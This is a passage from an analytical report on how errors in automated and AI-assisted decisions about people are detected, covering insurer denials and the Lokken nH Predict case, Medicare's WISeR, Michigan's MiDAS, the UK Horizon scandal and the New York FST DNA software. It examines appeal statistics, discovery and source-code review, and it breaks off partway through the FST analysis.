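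The gap between the three markets is also hard to interpret. Patients in the other two markets don't get an automatic outside review, which may partly explain why their insurers reverse fewer denials. Patients in the three markets also differ in age, health and the treatments they need. Insurers had to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals, so nobody can use these figures to calculate even the loose bounds available for 2024.

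### Nursing facility denials

Figures for a single service are more useful for finding a fault. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, the kind of stay the nurse's father needs. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12 per cent of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials.

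By the same arithmetic as before, between 17 and 99 per cent of all denials were reversible. The inspector general concludes only that some patients were at first denied necessary care and that the result raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed, which is about as much as the figures can support.

Two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) told UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, in a letter that it had reversed 99.7 per cent of appealed nursing facility denials. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth received 42 per cent of all such appeals and was largely responsible for the high overall rate. But for the average to be 95 per cent, the other insurers must have reversed about 92 per cent of theirs.

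Patients and doctors would have to be almost perfect at recognising wrong denials for their choice of cases to explain a rate that close to 100 per cent. It seems more likely that the insurer's appeal reviewers apply a different standard from its first reviewers, see better documents, or approve nearly everyone who appeals. Each of these would point to a fault in the procedure, because patients with the same medical needs would get different results depending on whether they appealed.

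The report also found a pattern that no patient could have seen. Insurers and their contractors denied 40 per cent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent from everyone else. Some of this difference may be medically justified, since residents already live where staff can look after them. But a rule that wrongly treats ordinary residential care as a substitute for skilled nursing would produce the same pattern. An auditor could now review a sample of those denials to find out whether they were justified.

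The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor that handled them. The agency that runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the report's recommendations. The report's published summary doesn't mention AI, so its figures can't show how many of the denials involved AI.

### The "90 per cent error rate" in the Lokken case

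One contractor in the report, naviHealth, is central to the best-known lawsuit over AI in health insurance, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. UnitedHealth Group owns both the insurer UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth, which uses a tool called nH Predict. It compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate what care the patient will need, including how long they should stay in a nursing facility.

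The families of two patients sued in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of medical professionals despite knowing that the tool "has a 90% error rate". That figure has since spread widely, often without an explanation of what it measures. Healthcare Dive reported when the families sued that, according to the suit, it is the share of nH Predict denials reversed after an appeal.

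The 90 per cent figure is the reversal rate for denials that were appealed. The suit also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal a denial. If both figures are right, known reversals make up 0.18 per cent of all denials, and the share of reversible denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent, because the 90 per cent doesn't cover denials that nobody appealed.

High reversal rates are also common without naviHealth. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the admission denials that naviHealth issued, but the overall rate was 95 per cent, so they must also have reversed roughly nine in ten of the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because the lawsuit is largely about patients whose coverage the insurer ended during a stay, while the inspector general counted only refused admissions. Still, a reversal rate of 90 per cent doesn't show that nH Predict is the cause.

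Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not measure the tool's accuracy, because a predicted length of stay can be wrong by three days or by thirty, and a doctor may ignore the prediction. To measure the tool's error, researchers would compare predicted stays with the care patients turned out to need, including patients who never appealed. They would have to be careful with patients whose coverage ended on the predicted day, because the insurer's decision could have made the prediction look correct.

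UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a tool that helps patients and staff plan future care. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer each doubtful case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

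A rule that only physicians may deny care doesn't prevent the software from influencing them. The senators wrote that their subcommittee had documented ways in which insurers' employees may have been under pressure to follow a machine's recommendations. They also noted that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The increase is a reason for suspicion, but the company could have changed other policies at the same time. Whether AI made the decisions in *Lokken* is still a question for the court.

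### What discovery in Lokken has yielded

Discovery, the legal process in which each side obtains information from the other, has so far shown more about the basis of the 90 per cent figure than about the tool. UnitedHealth asked the plaintiffs to identify everything that supported the figure. The plaintiffs' answers from September 2025 are attached to a later filing by their lawyers, Riebel, Asp and colleagues (2026), *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*.

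The plaintiffs named as sources investigative articles by the health news site STAT, three former naviHealth employees, the Senate investigation, and conversations with more than 150 people who believed naviHealth and the tool had denied their claims. They said the patients, relatives and medical staff on their witness list might know more. They gave the same sources for the claim that 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. None of these sources is a test of the tool on a representative set of patients. The plaintiffs said it was too early to ask, because UnitedHealth had not yet given them the information they needed.

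The answers also show how people come to suspect that an AI was involved when no notice mentions it. In the case of one patient, Jackie Martin, a social worker at the nursing facility said that nH Predict was in use. The 150 people who contacted the lawyers only believed that the tool had played a part. As with the Workday applicants, a notice would have shown who was affected, but not whether the tool's prediction was wrong.

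The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over additional documents about how nH Predict works, why it was developed, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board about the tool, and documents from government investigations into its use of AI for this kind of care.

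The judge did not require UnitedHealth to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the tool. So under this order, the plaintiffs can read about the tool but can't run it on their own cases, as an expert would need to do to measure how often it is wrong.

An earlier ruling removed most of the plaintiffs' claims, leaving the argument that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. To win, the plaintiffs need to show that software took the physicians' place, but not that it decided badly. The case could therefore end in a large award for patients without anyone establishing the tool's error rate, or in a victory for UnitedHealth even if the tool performs poorly.

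Hilton (2026) reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the order covered tens of thousands of documents. In May the court gave the company more time. By August, Riebel and colleagues were still arguing with UnitedHealth about other records, and a request to let the case proceed on behalf of all affected patients was due on 31 December. The court has since issued further scheduling orders, so that date may have changed. Discovery has given the plaintiffs' lawyers internal documents, but it doesn't appear to have produced a public measurement of the tool's accuracy.

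The case also suggests that a successful appeal may correct one decision without changing how the insurer makes the next. The nurse's father, for example, could win an appeal on Monday and get a new notice ending his coverage on Friday. A naviHealth supervisor told the Martin family's side to expect more such notices. The senators have asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients won an appeal against a notice and then received another, and how soon.

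### Medicare's AI-assisted programme

AI's involvement is clearer in a newer programme called WISeR, which the government began testing in traditional Medicare in six states in January 2026. Private contractors use AI and other technology to review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators.

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites early Washington Post figures for Texas. Contractors initially approved about 62 per cent of requests, and the share rose to 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58 per cent of the requests that failed the first review.

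This review took place inside the programme, which could make it more informative than a set of appeals. If physicians looked at every request that failed the first time, the result didn't depend on who chose to appeal. But the figures don't show whether the physicians disagreed with the software, had more documents, or handled requests that the software was designed to pass on to them. They also come from a short period in one state.

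Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a WISeR contractor can earn money by refusing a request that doesn't meet Medicare's rules, unless the patient's side gets the refusal reversed on appeal or by resubmitting the request. This should discourage refusals that people are likely to contest successfully. It does much less to discourage wrong refusals that nobody will contest, since the contractor can be paid for those unless someone else notices the error. A programme that paid contractors according to a random audit would not depend on patients to contest wrong refusals.

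### High internal scores at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An organisation can also look for errors by reviewing its own decisions, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals does. Its judges rule on appeals from US veterans who were refused disability benefits, and veterans who lose can appeal to a federal court. This allows an unusually clean comparison between internal review and an outside court, although the decisions were made without AI in the period discussed below.

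*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. Throughout that time, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for a team of staff lawyers to check. If the lawyers found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the error before issuing the decision. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court overturned.

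The Board's reported accuracy was usually above 90 per cent, yet when veterans went to court, the court sent back most of the cases it decided. Both figures could be right if veterans mainly appealed decisions that were more likely to be wrong. For example, if veterans took eight of every 100 decisions to court and the court sent back six, it would have sent back 75 per cent of the cases it saw, while the Board could still have been right in 94 per cent of all its decisions. The court also often sends a case back because the Board explained its decision poorly, and the veteran may then lose again.

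The random selection avoids this difficulty because the reviewed and unreviewed cases were alike except for the review. If the lawyers were catching the errors that mattered in court, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have overturned fewer of them. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

They conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design. The Board used the same review to correct errors and to produce its accuracy score, so every error the lawyers recorded lowered the score. A narrow definition of error kept the score high but left the lawyers with little to correct.

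An AI developer that reports 95 per cent accuracy from its own reviews could be in a similar position. The score depends on what the reviewers count as an error, and they may report to someone who wants a high score. The developer could test its review as Ho and colleagues did, by reviewing a random sample of decisions and checking whether outsiders later overturn a smaller share of these than of the unreviewed decisions.

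### Tax notices that nobody answered

The studies of appeals leave out people who never respond, and the Veterans' study looked for errors mainly through court outcomes. A study by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), included both people who responded and people who did not.

The IRS uses computers to check tax returns for arithmetic mistakes and mismatched numbers. If a parent enters a child's Social Security number wrongly, the IRS can remove the tax benefit for that child and send a "math error" notice. The parent then has 60 days to ask the IRS to reverse the change. A parent who misses that deadline loses the right to challenge the change in the Tax Court before paying. These checks follow fixed rules and are not AI in the sense of a model that learns from data.

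In its 2011 report to Congress, the Advocate's office examined notices about dependants' identification numbers on returns for 2009. The IRS had later reversed at least part of its change on 55 per cent of the returns. As with the medical appeals, some reversals came after the taxpayer supplied a correct number, so the computer had correctly flagged an error on the return. But the office found that the IRS could have resolved 56 per cent of the errors from information it already held, such as the same child's number on an earlier return.

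The researchers then sampled cases in which the IRS had not reversed the change, including those of people who never responded, and checked them against the agency's records. Many of these taxpayers had also been entitled to the benefit. This gave the Advocate evidence about *u* in the earlier formula, the share of uncontested decisions that were wrong. None of the appeal figures can provide that evidence.

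The software had correctly detected that a number didn't match, but the procedure took away the benefit without looking for the right number in the agency's own files. Based on the check, the IRS could repair the procedure by adding that search. It could also have found the fault without waiting for a complaint, by sampling its notices and looking up the children.

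## Civil lawsuits that opened automated systems to inspection

When an organisation doesn't look for faults in its own system, an affected person can sometimes sue to make it disclose its files. Lawsuits do this through discovery, which gave the *Lokken* plaintiffs documents about nH Predict but not its code.

The best-documented examples involve older systems: a formula that allocated home care in Arkansas, a budget calculator in Idaho, rule-based fraud software in Michigan, and the UK Post Office's accounting software. They provide evidence about access to a system, but very little about telling people that an AI was involved.

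### From a complaint to the source code

Suppose the nurse in Denver sues the tenant-screening company. In her complaint, the document that starts the case, she has to allege facts that make a violation plausible, before she has seen anything inside the company. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell tenant-screening reports to follow reasonable procedures to make them accurate. She therefore has a case if her letter lists an eviction in Pueblo, but probably not if it says only that an AI contributed.

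If the judge lets the claim proceed, the applicant's lawyers can request documents, data and code. They might ask for the matching rule's specification, any test results, and earlier complaints from people matched to strangers' evictions. US federal rules allow requests that are relevant and proportionate to what is at stake, so a judge might order the company to produce its code in a case about thousands of applicants but not in a dispute over one application fee.

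The company will probably object that the code is a trade secret. US courts don't treat that as an absolute bar, because a judge can issue a protective order limiting who sees the material and what they may do with it. Under these orders, often only lawyers and named experts may read source code, on a computer with no internet connection. The nurse may never see the code, and the other people with false evictions may never hear what the experts found.

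Her expert would want to run test files as well as read the code, for example changing the nurse's surname to see whether the eviction disappears. In the lecture slides *Contestability*, Bellovin warns that source code may be necessary but is not sufficient. For a model that learns from data, the expert also needs the training data, which may contain other people's private information. The software may also have changed since the refusal, so Landau and colleagues want agencies to keep records of each version so that the same inputs produce the same output when someone challenges a decision.

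Lawyers can also question the developer's staff under oath in a deposition. This is often the only way to learn that a test never took place, since there may be no document to request.

### Idaho's budget tool

Depositions were decisive in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about Idaho's care programme for adults with developmental disabilities. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and software converts the answers into a budget. For one woman, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then processed her other answers.

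Participants and their families suspected a fault when budgets fell even though needs had not. ACLU of Idaho's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014) alleges that budgets were cut by up to 42 per cent, that the notices gave no reasons, and that the state health department described its methods as "secrets". Appeals had corrected individual budgets but had not changed the tool. A hearing officer restored K.W.'s budget to $102,380 one year, but the next year the software set it at $72,149. In another participant's case, the hearing officer held that he had no power to change the result if the department had entered the right information.

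The participants sued in 2012, and an early injunction stopped the cuts and required the department to release documents about the calculation. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what the plaintiffs then learned. The department had started with 3,512 participants' records and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. The department did not find out at the time why the software had rejected the last few hundred, but a later analysis showed that they lacked crucial assessment data.

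The department replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. The judge answered that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to a lack of quality control. A large sample can still be unrepresentative, and the department's own analyst had found that one region supplied far too few records because its record-keeping had changed.

The department had barely begun to evaluate the tool. It estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, but it had never counted them, and it had not recalculated the tool each year as it knew it should. Before the department abolished a procedure called reconsideration in 2011, staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. That rate may overstate the problem, as such rates often do, but it was a good reason to test the tool. A manager testified that the department checked complaints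 for signs of wrong results, but that this was not "a real good process".

The lawsuit also delayed some of the work that might have fixed the tool. The same manager testified that the department had planned regular tests but stopped them during the case on legal advice. Testing software during a lawsuit may produce evidence against the defendant.

In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was unreliable enough to violate participants' right to due process, meaning fair procedures before the state takes something from them. A settlement then set a goal of replacing the tool by 2019. But the publisher of the replacement refused to let participants see its manual, and stopped working with Idaho when a judge ruled that they must have access. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held the department in contempt for missing its deadline, but accepted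 that it had made serious efforts. By January 2026 the state was back to "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

The lawsuit was much better at limiting the damage than at producing a sound tool, and participants got protection sooner. The injunction, which the court later extended to everyone in the programme, returned budgets to their levels before July 2011. The settlement lets people keep their earlier budgets where those are higher.

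### Two coding mistakes in Arkansas

In January 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. The algorithm sorted people into groups by their assessment answers and set their hours by group. Seven people sued a year later, alleging that the change had cut hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

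The state had published a notice of the new rule, but the court later found that the notice did not explain the nature and significance of the change. Many people probably first noticed a problem when the state cut their hours of care even though their condition had not improved.

The litigation brought at least two coding mistakes to light. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The software also mishandled cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and in most cases reduced their hours. A woman with cerebral palsy could have confirmed that her diagnosis was entered correctly on her assessment form and still had no way of knowing that the software mishandled it.

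The state had adopted the algorithm as an objective tool. It was objective in that it applied the same rules to everyone, so it also repeated the same mistake wherever the faulty code applied. A quality check that compared the form with the patient would have missed this, because finding the mistake required comparing the form with what the software did.

According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the judge temporarily protected the seven plaintiffs within two weeks of the lawsuit, then barred the algorithm statewide in May 2018 because the public notice had been inadequate. He did not base the decision on the coding mistakes. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department got an emergency rule approved the same week. The judge held the department in contempt for continuing to use the algorithm,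 but the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt ruling 5–2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette later reported.

So the plaintiffs could win on the issue of public notice without any court measuring the algorithm's accuracy. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) describes a later lawsuit over reduced and terminated care under the programme, which the department settled with a promise to change its practices.

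### Michigan's fraud software

From October 2013, Michigan used its automated MiDAS system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, decide whether they were guilty and start collecting the money. The system followed fixed rules, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes in detail in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

MiDAS flagged people whose employers had paid them during a quarter in which they also drew benefits. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. For example, if a cook earned $5,200 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would credit her with $400 in every week, so she would appear to have hidden eight weeks of wages. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, had supposedly earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

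MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. It issued a fraud finding against anyone who did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same for anyone who chose "I needed the money" as the reason for claiming, even if they had denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits.

Many people missed the questionnaire. The software reviewed claims up to six years old, so it sent the questionnaire to people who had long since stopped checking their accounts. Those who had chosen paperless contact got an email that told them to log in but didn't mention fraud. When letters came back undelivered, MiDAS kept using the same addresses. It later sent two decisions with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither gave the agency's reasons for thinking the person had lied on purpose. In the chain formula, *a* was low, and the software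 treated the resulting lack of replies as proof of guilt.

Some plaintiffs said they learned of the fraud accusation only when the state seized a tax refund or they tried to claim again. Based on the agency's logs, several of them, or someone using their accounts, appear to have logged in earlier. A notice is a poor warning if people can open it without realising it accuses them of fraud.

### What the Michigan lawsuits added

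Claimants sued in April 2015 (*Zynda*), and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the claimants' lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. The agency's director later testified that she had acted because staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. Besides the lawsuit, the agency faced criticism from federal and state auditors over the system, including its automatic findings of intent and its handling of undelivered mail.

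Discovery in a second lawsuit, *Cahoo*, therefore came too late to find the main fault, but it helped show what people inside the agency had known. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* reports that a lawyer who had led the agency's policy unit says that he advised against the fraud decision trees and that nobody acted on his advice. He was a defendant, so he had a reason to say this. Another official testified that the two of them had checked whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud and had concluded that it did not.

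The system's logs also let the court compare what staff said with what the computer had recorded. In the case of another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, one employee swore that she had decided the matter herself, and another said she saw no evidence of an automatic decision. The log showed that someone had opened the cases and about four hours later a computer process had moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed".

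The state never settled on one count of computer decisions, which matters for AI notices. MIRS News Service reported that MiDAS had resolved 40,195 of 62,784 cases under review, or 64 per cent. Yet the agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of its fraud findings might fit the *Zynda* plaintiffs' definition of automatic decisions. Staff could also work through the same decision trees by hand, so a letter saying "a member of staff decided your case" might have been true and still have hidden the defect.

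### A review of decisions that nobody had appealed

Under the 2017 *Zynda* settlement, the agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that the accused people had not appealed. The review therefore provided direct evidence about *u*, the share of uncontested decisions that a reviewer would reverse.

Associated Press (2017) reported a 93 per cent error rate among the first 20,000 or so cases that the computer had handled alone. Staff had played some part in a further batch of about 28,000 cases, and the agency had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those reviewed by May, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Robert Charette, in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018), gave final figures of 85 per cent for computer decisions and 44 per cent for those with some human involvement.

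The often-repeated 93 per cent is therefore an early figure for one group of cases. It also doesn't mean that 93 per cent of those people were entitled to their benefits. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, because silence does not prove intent. Some of those claimants may still have been overpaid, and a few may have lied. But the result is hard to dispute as evidence of a defective procedure, and almost none of that evidence would have appeared in appeal statistics.

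The agency also agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email and to keep delaying collection during appeals. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports refunds of more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, or roughly $520 each. About 500 people had not yet claimed theirs. A letter reconsidering one *Cahoo* plaintiff's case had come back as undeliverable.

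### Years of reports about Horizon

The people who ran UK post offices reported problems with the Post Office's Horizon system for years, whereas Michigan's claimants often did not know they had anything to report. Horizon is therefore a good test of what reports achieve when outsiders can't see the records.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run branches, used it for their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held them responsible. Many rang the helpline and were told that nobody else had the problem. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, most of which the Post Office had prosecuted itself.

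Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called for help 91 times. The Post Office sued him. In 2007 the High Court found no evidence of a fault in Horizon and ordered him to pay about £26,000, plus about £321,000 in costs. He represented himself, without the records or experts needed to challenge the software.

Outside reviewers also struggled. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to look into complaints. In their interim report a year later, they described two defects that the Post Office had told them about and that had affected 76 branches, but said they had so far found no system-wide problem. They depended on the Post Office for much of their information.

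Fujitsu's engineers had found some defects by investigating calls from branches, and they recorded faults and workarounds in an internal Known Error Log. About 550 claimants in *Bates v Post Office* obtained this log through the English version of discovery, after the Post Office had resisted handing it over. Experts for both sides could then compare the log with incident records to see which faults had affected branch accounts.

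In December 2019 the High Court ruled that defects had caused false shortfalls and that the original Horizon system was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. More complaints would probably not have settled the matter much sooner, because the Post Office could treat each one as a separate case of carelessness or theft. The claimants needed the records that connected the complaints. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of sub-postmasters' convictions.

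### The English presumption about computers

English law made such challenges harder. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption is reasonable for a shop's till receipt, but with a system like Horizon, the accused must produce evidence of a fault when the other side holds the error log.

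The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption between January and April 2025, but this did not itself change the law. The ministry wanted to distinguish complex software such as Horizon from routine digital evidence such as text messages, which would be hard to use in court if every case required proof that a phone worked.

### Cost, delay and forgotten cases

People can usually bring lawsuits on this scale only if they have lost a lot of money or someone else pays the lawyers. In Idaho the judge awarded the plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees for the first four years, partly because they had needed to investigate the budget tool. In *Bates*, legal and funding costs took up most of the £57.75 million settlement. Few people would sue alone over $520, the average refund in Michigan.

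Group lawsuits can spread the cost of suing, but the Michigan court refused to let the *Cahoo* plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused. The system had failed different people in different ways, so no single answer would decide all their claims. The court thought that people judged guilty only for not answering the questionnaire might have formed a suitable group. But the plaintiffs in that position had gone bankrupt without listing their legal claims as assets, which made them poor representatives. Some of the people a faulty system harms most may therefore be badly placed to challenge it.

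The remaining plaintiffs then lost to two supervisors on appeal. The court said that no clearly established law had shown the supervisors that these notices and appeal rights were inadequate, so it did not need to decide whether the notices were unconstitutional (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*).

Delay is a serious drawback of lawsuits, though more for final results than for early protection. Michigan's separate *Bauserman* case took nearly nine years to reach a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr. The first *Ledgerwood* order took less than two weeks. An organisation that wants to find defects early still can't rely on lawsuits, because the technical evidence tends to emerge long after the harm.

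These cases are also famous because the plaintiffs found serious faults. When experts find no serious fault in a system, the plaintiffs may drop the claim or settle quietly, and a protective order may keep the findings secret. Therefore, nobody can use the well-known cases to calculate how often inspections expose defects.

Some results were less damning. The *Bates* judgment found that the version of Horizon in use from 2017 was far more robust than its predecessors. Outside decisions about people, NASA engineers examined Toyota's throttle software for US regulators and in 2011 reported finding no electronic cause for reports of dangerous sudden acceleration. Two years later, in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an expert who had spent much longer with the source code testified that it contained serious defects, and the jury found Toyota liable. The reassurance from an inspection that finds nothing therefore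 depends on how much time and access the inspectors had.

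## Defence challenges to forensic software

A criminal defendant has a stronger reason than most civil plaintiffs to look for faults in software, because a wrong result could send him to prison. He may also have more help, since the state must provide a lawyer if he faces prison and can't afford one, and a public defender's office may see results from the same program in hundreds of cases.

Defendants in these cases usually learn that software played a part even without a notice, because a prosecutor who wants a jury to hear that a program linked the defendant to a gun must normally disclose that result before trial. The two sides mostly argue about access to the system itself.

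Most of the software in these cases interprets DNA. It applies statistical models that scientists designed and, unlike many AI systems, doesn't learn from a large collection of past examples. Like the civil lawsuits, these cases therefore show what access to a system can reveal, but not the effect of telling people that AI was used.

### What prosecutors must disclose

Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. This includes facts that undermine the prosecution's witnesses. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also requires federal prosecutors, if the defendant asks, to hand over test results, other relevant documents, and their experts' opinions and the reasons for them. States have their own versions of these rules.

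These duties mainly cover information that the prosecution and its investigators hold. A crime laboratory can buy DNA software without seeing the source code, so the prosecutor may have no code to disclose. Prosecutors also cannot disclose a fault that nobody on their side has noticed. A defendant can subpoena the vendor, but the judge may cancel the subpoena. Unlike civil plaintiffs, criminal defendants can rarely question the developers under oath before trial.

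He can also ask the judge to keep the software's result from the jury. Federal courts and most states apply the test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). The judge considers whether scientists can test the method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which requires only general acceptance.

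A program can pass these tests and still contain a serious fault. In FindLaw's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), a federal appeals court explained that the prosecution has to show that the method is probably reliable, which is a lower standard than showing the result is correct. Many defendants also never test the software at trial. Anderson, for example, pleaded guilty after losing his challenge.

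### DNA mixtures and the likelihood ratio

Suppose police swab a gun that several people have handled. The laboratory examines places in the DNA, called loci, where people tend to differ. Each person has at most two variants, called alleles, at a locus, so five alleles at one locus mean that at least three people touched the gun. With very little DNA, some alleles may fail to show up and stray ones may appear. Analysts often can't interpret such a mixture by hand, so they use probabilistic genotyping software.

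The software reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the DNA results if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

If the results would occur 2 times in 100 with the defendant's DNA and once in 10,000 with a stranger's, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.0001 = 200. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defendant. The odds that he touched the gun also depend on the other evidence, so a ratio of 200 does not mean those odds are 200 to 1.

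Experts have three main ways to check such a program.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation study: run the program on mixtures from known people | How often it links the wrong person or misses the right one | Later changes to the program; kinds of mixture the study left out; ratios of the wrong size |
| Source-code review: read the program, and ideally run it | Differences between what the program does and what its makers have described | Faults that appear only with unusual data; mistakes in how a laboratory uses the program |
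| Independent rerun: put the same data through another program, or a copy built from the published method | Results that depend on one program | Mistakes the programs share; which program is wrong when they disagree |

A validation study can't directly check the size of a likelihood ratio. The scientists know whose DNA they put into a test mixture, but they have no agreed correct ratio to compare with the program's answer. If a program gives a real contributor a ratio of 5,000 when a sound program would give 50, the result still counts as a success.

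### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The New York City Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's DNA laboratory, developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010. A state commission approved it on the basis of the laboratory's own validation study of 439 DNA mixtures, each from two or three people. According to Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, the laboratory started using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, changed the code and restarted it in June without telling the commission about the change. By 2017 it had used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations.

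For more than five years the laboratory refused to show FST's code to defence experts, even under a court order that would have required them to keep it confidential. Its analysts testified about FST's results, but according to Torres, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, they could not explain how the program had reached those results.

Torres's colleague Clinton Hughes, a lawyer, wrote a program with help from college interns that was meant to do the same calculations as FST, and ran it on data from the laboratory's validation study. The two programs agreed in many cases but not in all, and Hughes's team could not work out why. The fault might have been in FST or in their own program.

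In another case, in 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence the code for FST. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which could make FST ignore part of the DNA evidence. The laboratory had not mentioned this function in testimony or published papers.

For each locus, the function adds up the frequencies of the mixture's alleles in each of four population groups. If any total is at least 97 per cent, FST drops that locus from the calculation. Errors in the data sometimes pushed these totals above 100 per cent, and the function seems to have been a quick workaround.

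A mixture that contains nearly every common allele at a locus would fit most people, so a match there is weak evidence. But if the defendant has an allele missing from the mixture, the locus is evidence in his favour. FST multiplies the likelihood ratios from all the loci. Suppose 14 of them together give a ratio of 500 and the fifteenth gives 0.1. The full result is 50, which the laboratory called "moderate" support for the prosecution. If FST drops the fifteenth locus, the result is 500, or "strong" support, and the report would not show that a locus had been dropped.

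Caproni's order at first barred Adams from revealing the details. In June 2017 a senior laboratory official swore that the change had not needed the commission's approval because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". Later that year the news organisation ProPublica asked the court to release the code, and the judge made it public.

Torres writes that the laboratory was already replacing FST when the defence got the code, but later accounts sometimes overstate what the review achieved. In a 2021 opinion published on Justia, for example, a New Jersey appeals court wrote that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that the laboratory had to eliminate it. The review did have consequences in court. According to Midpage, a legal research service, New Jersey judges reversed a conviction in *State v. Rochat* (2022) because the prosecution had not shown that scientists generally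 accepted FST. The defence had argued, among other things, that the source code revealed serious errors.

### What the dropped data changed

Once the code was public, Matthews and colleagues could run FST with the function on and then off. They used the laboratory's own 439 mixtures, so they knew who had contributed to each one. FST dropped data from 104 of the mixtures, or about 24 per cent.

They compared every mixture with its real contributors. They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors, who represented innocent defendants.

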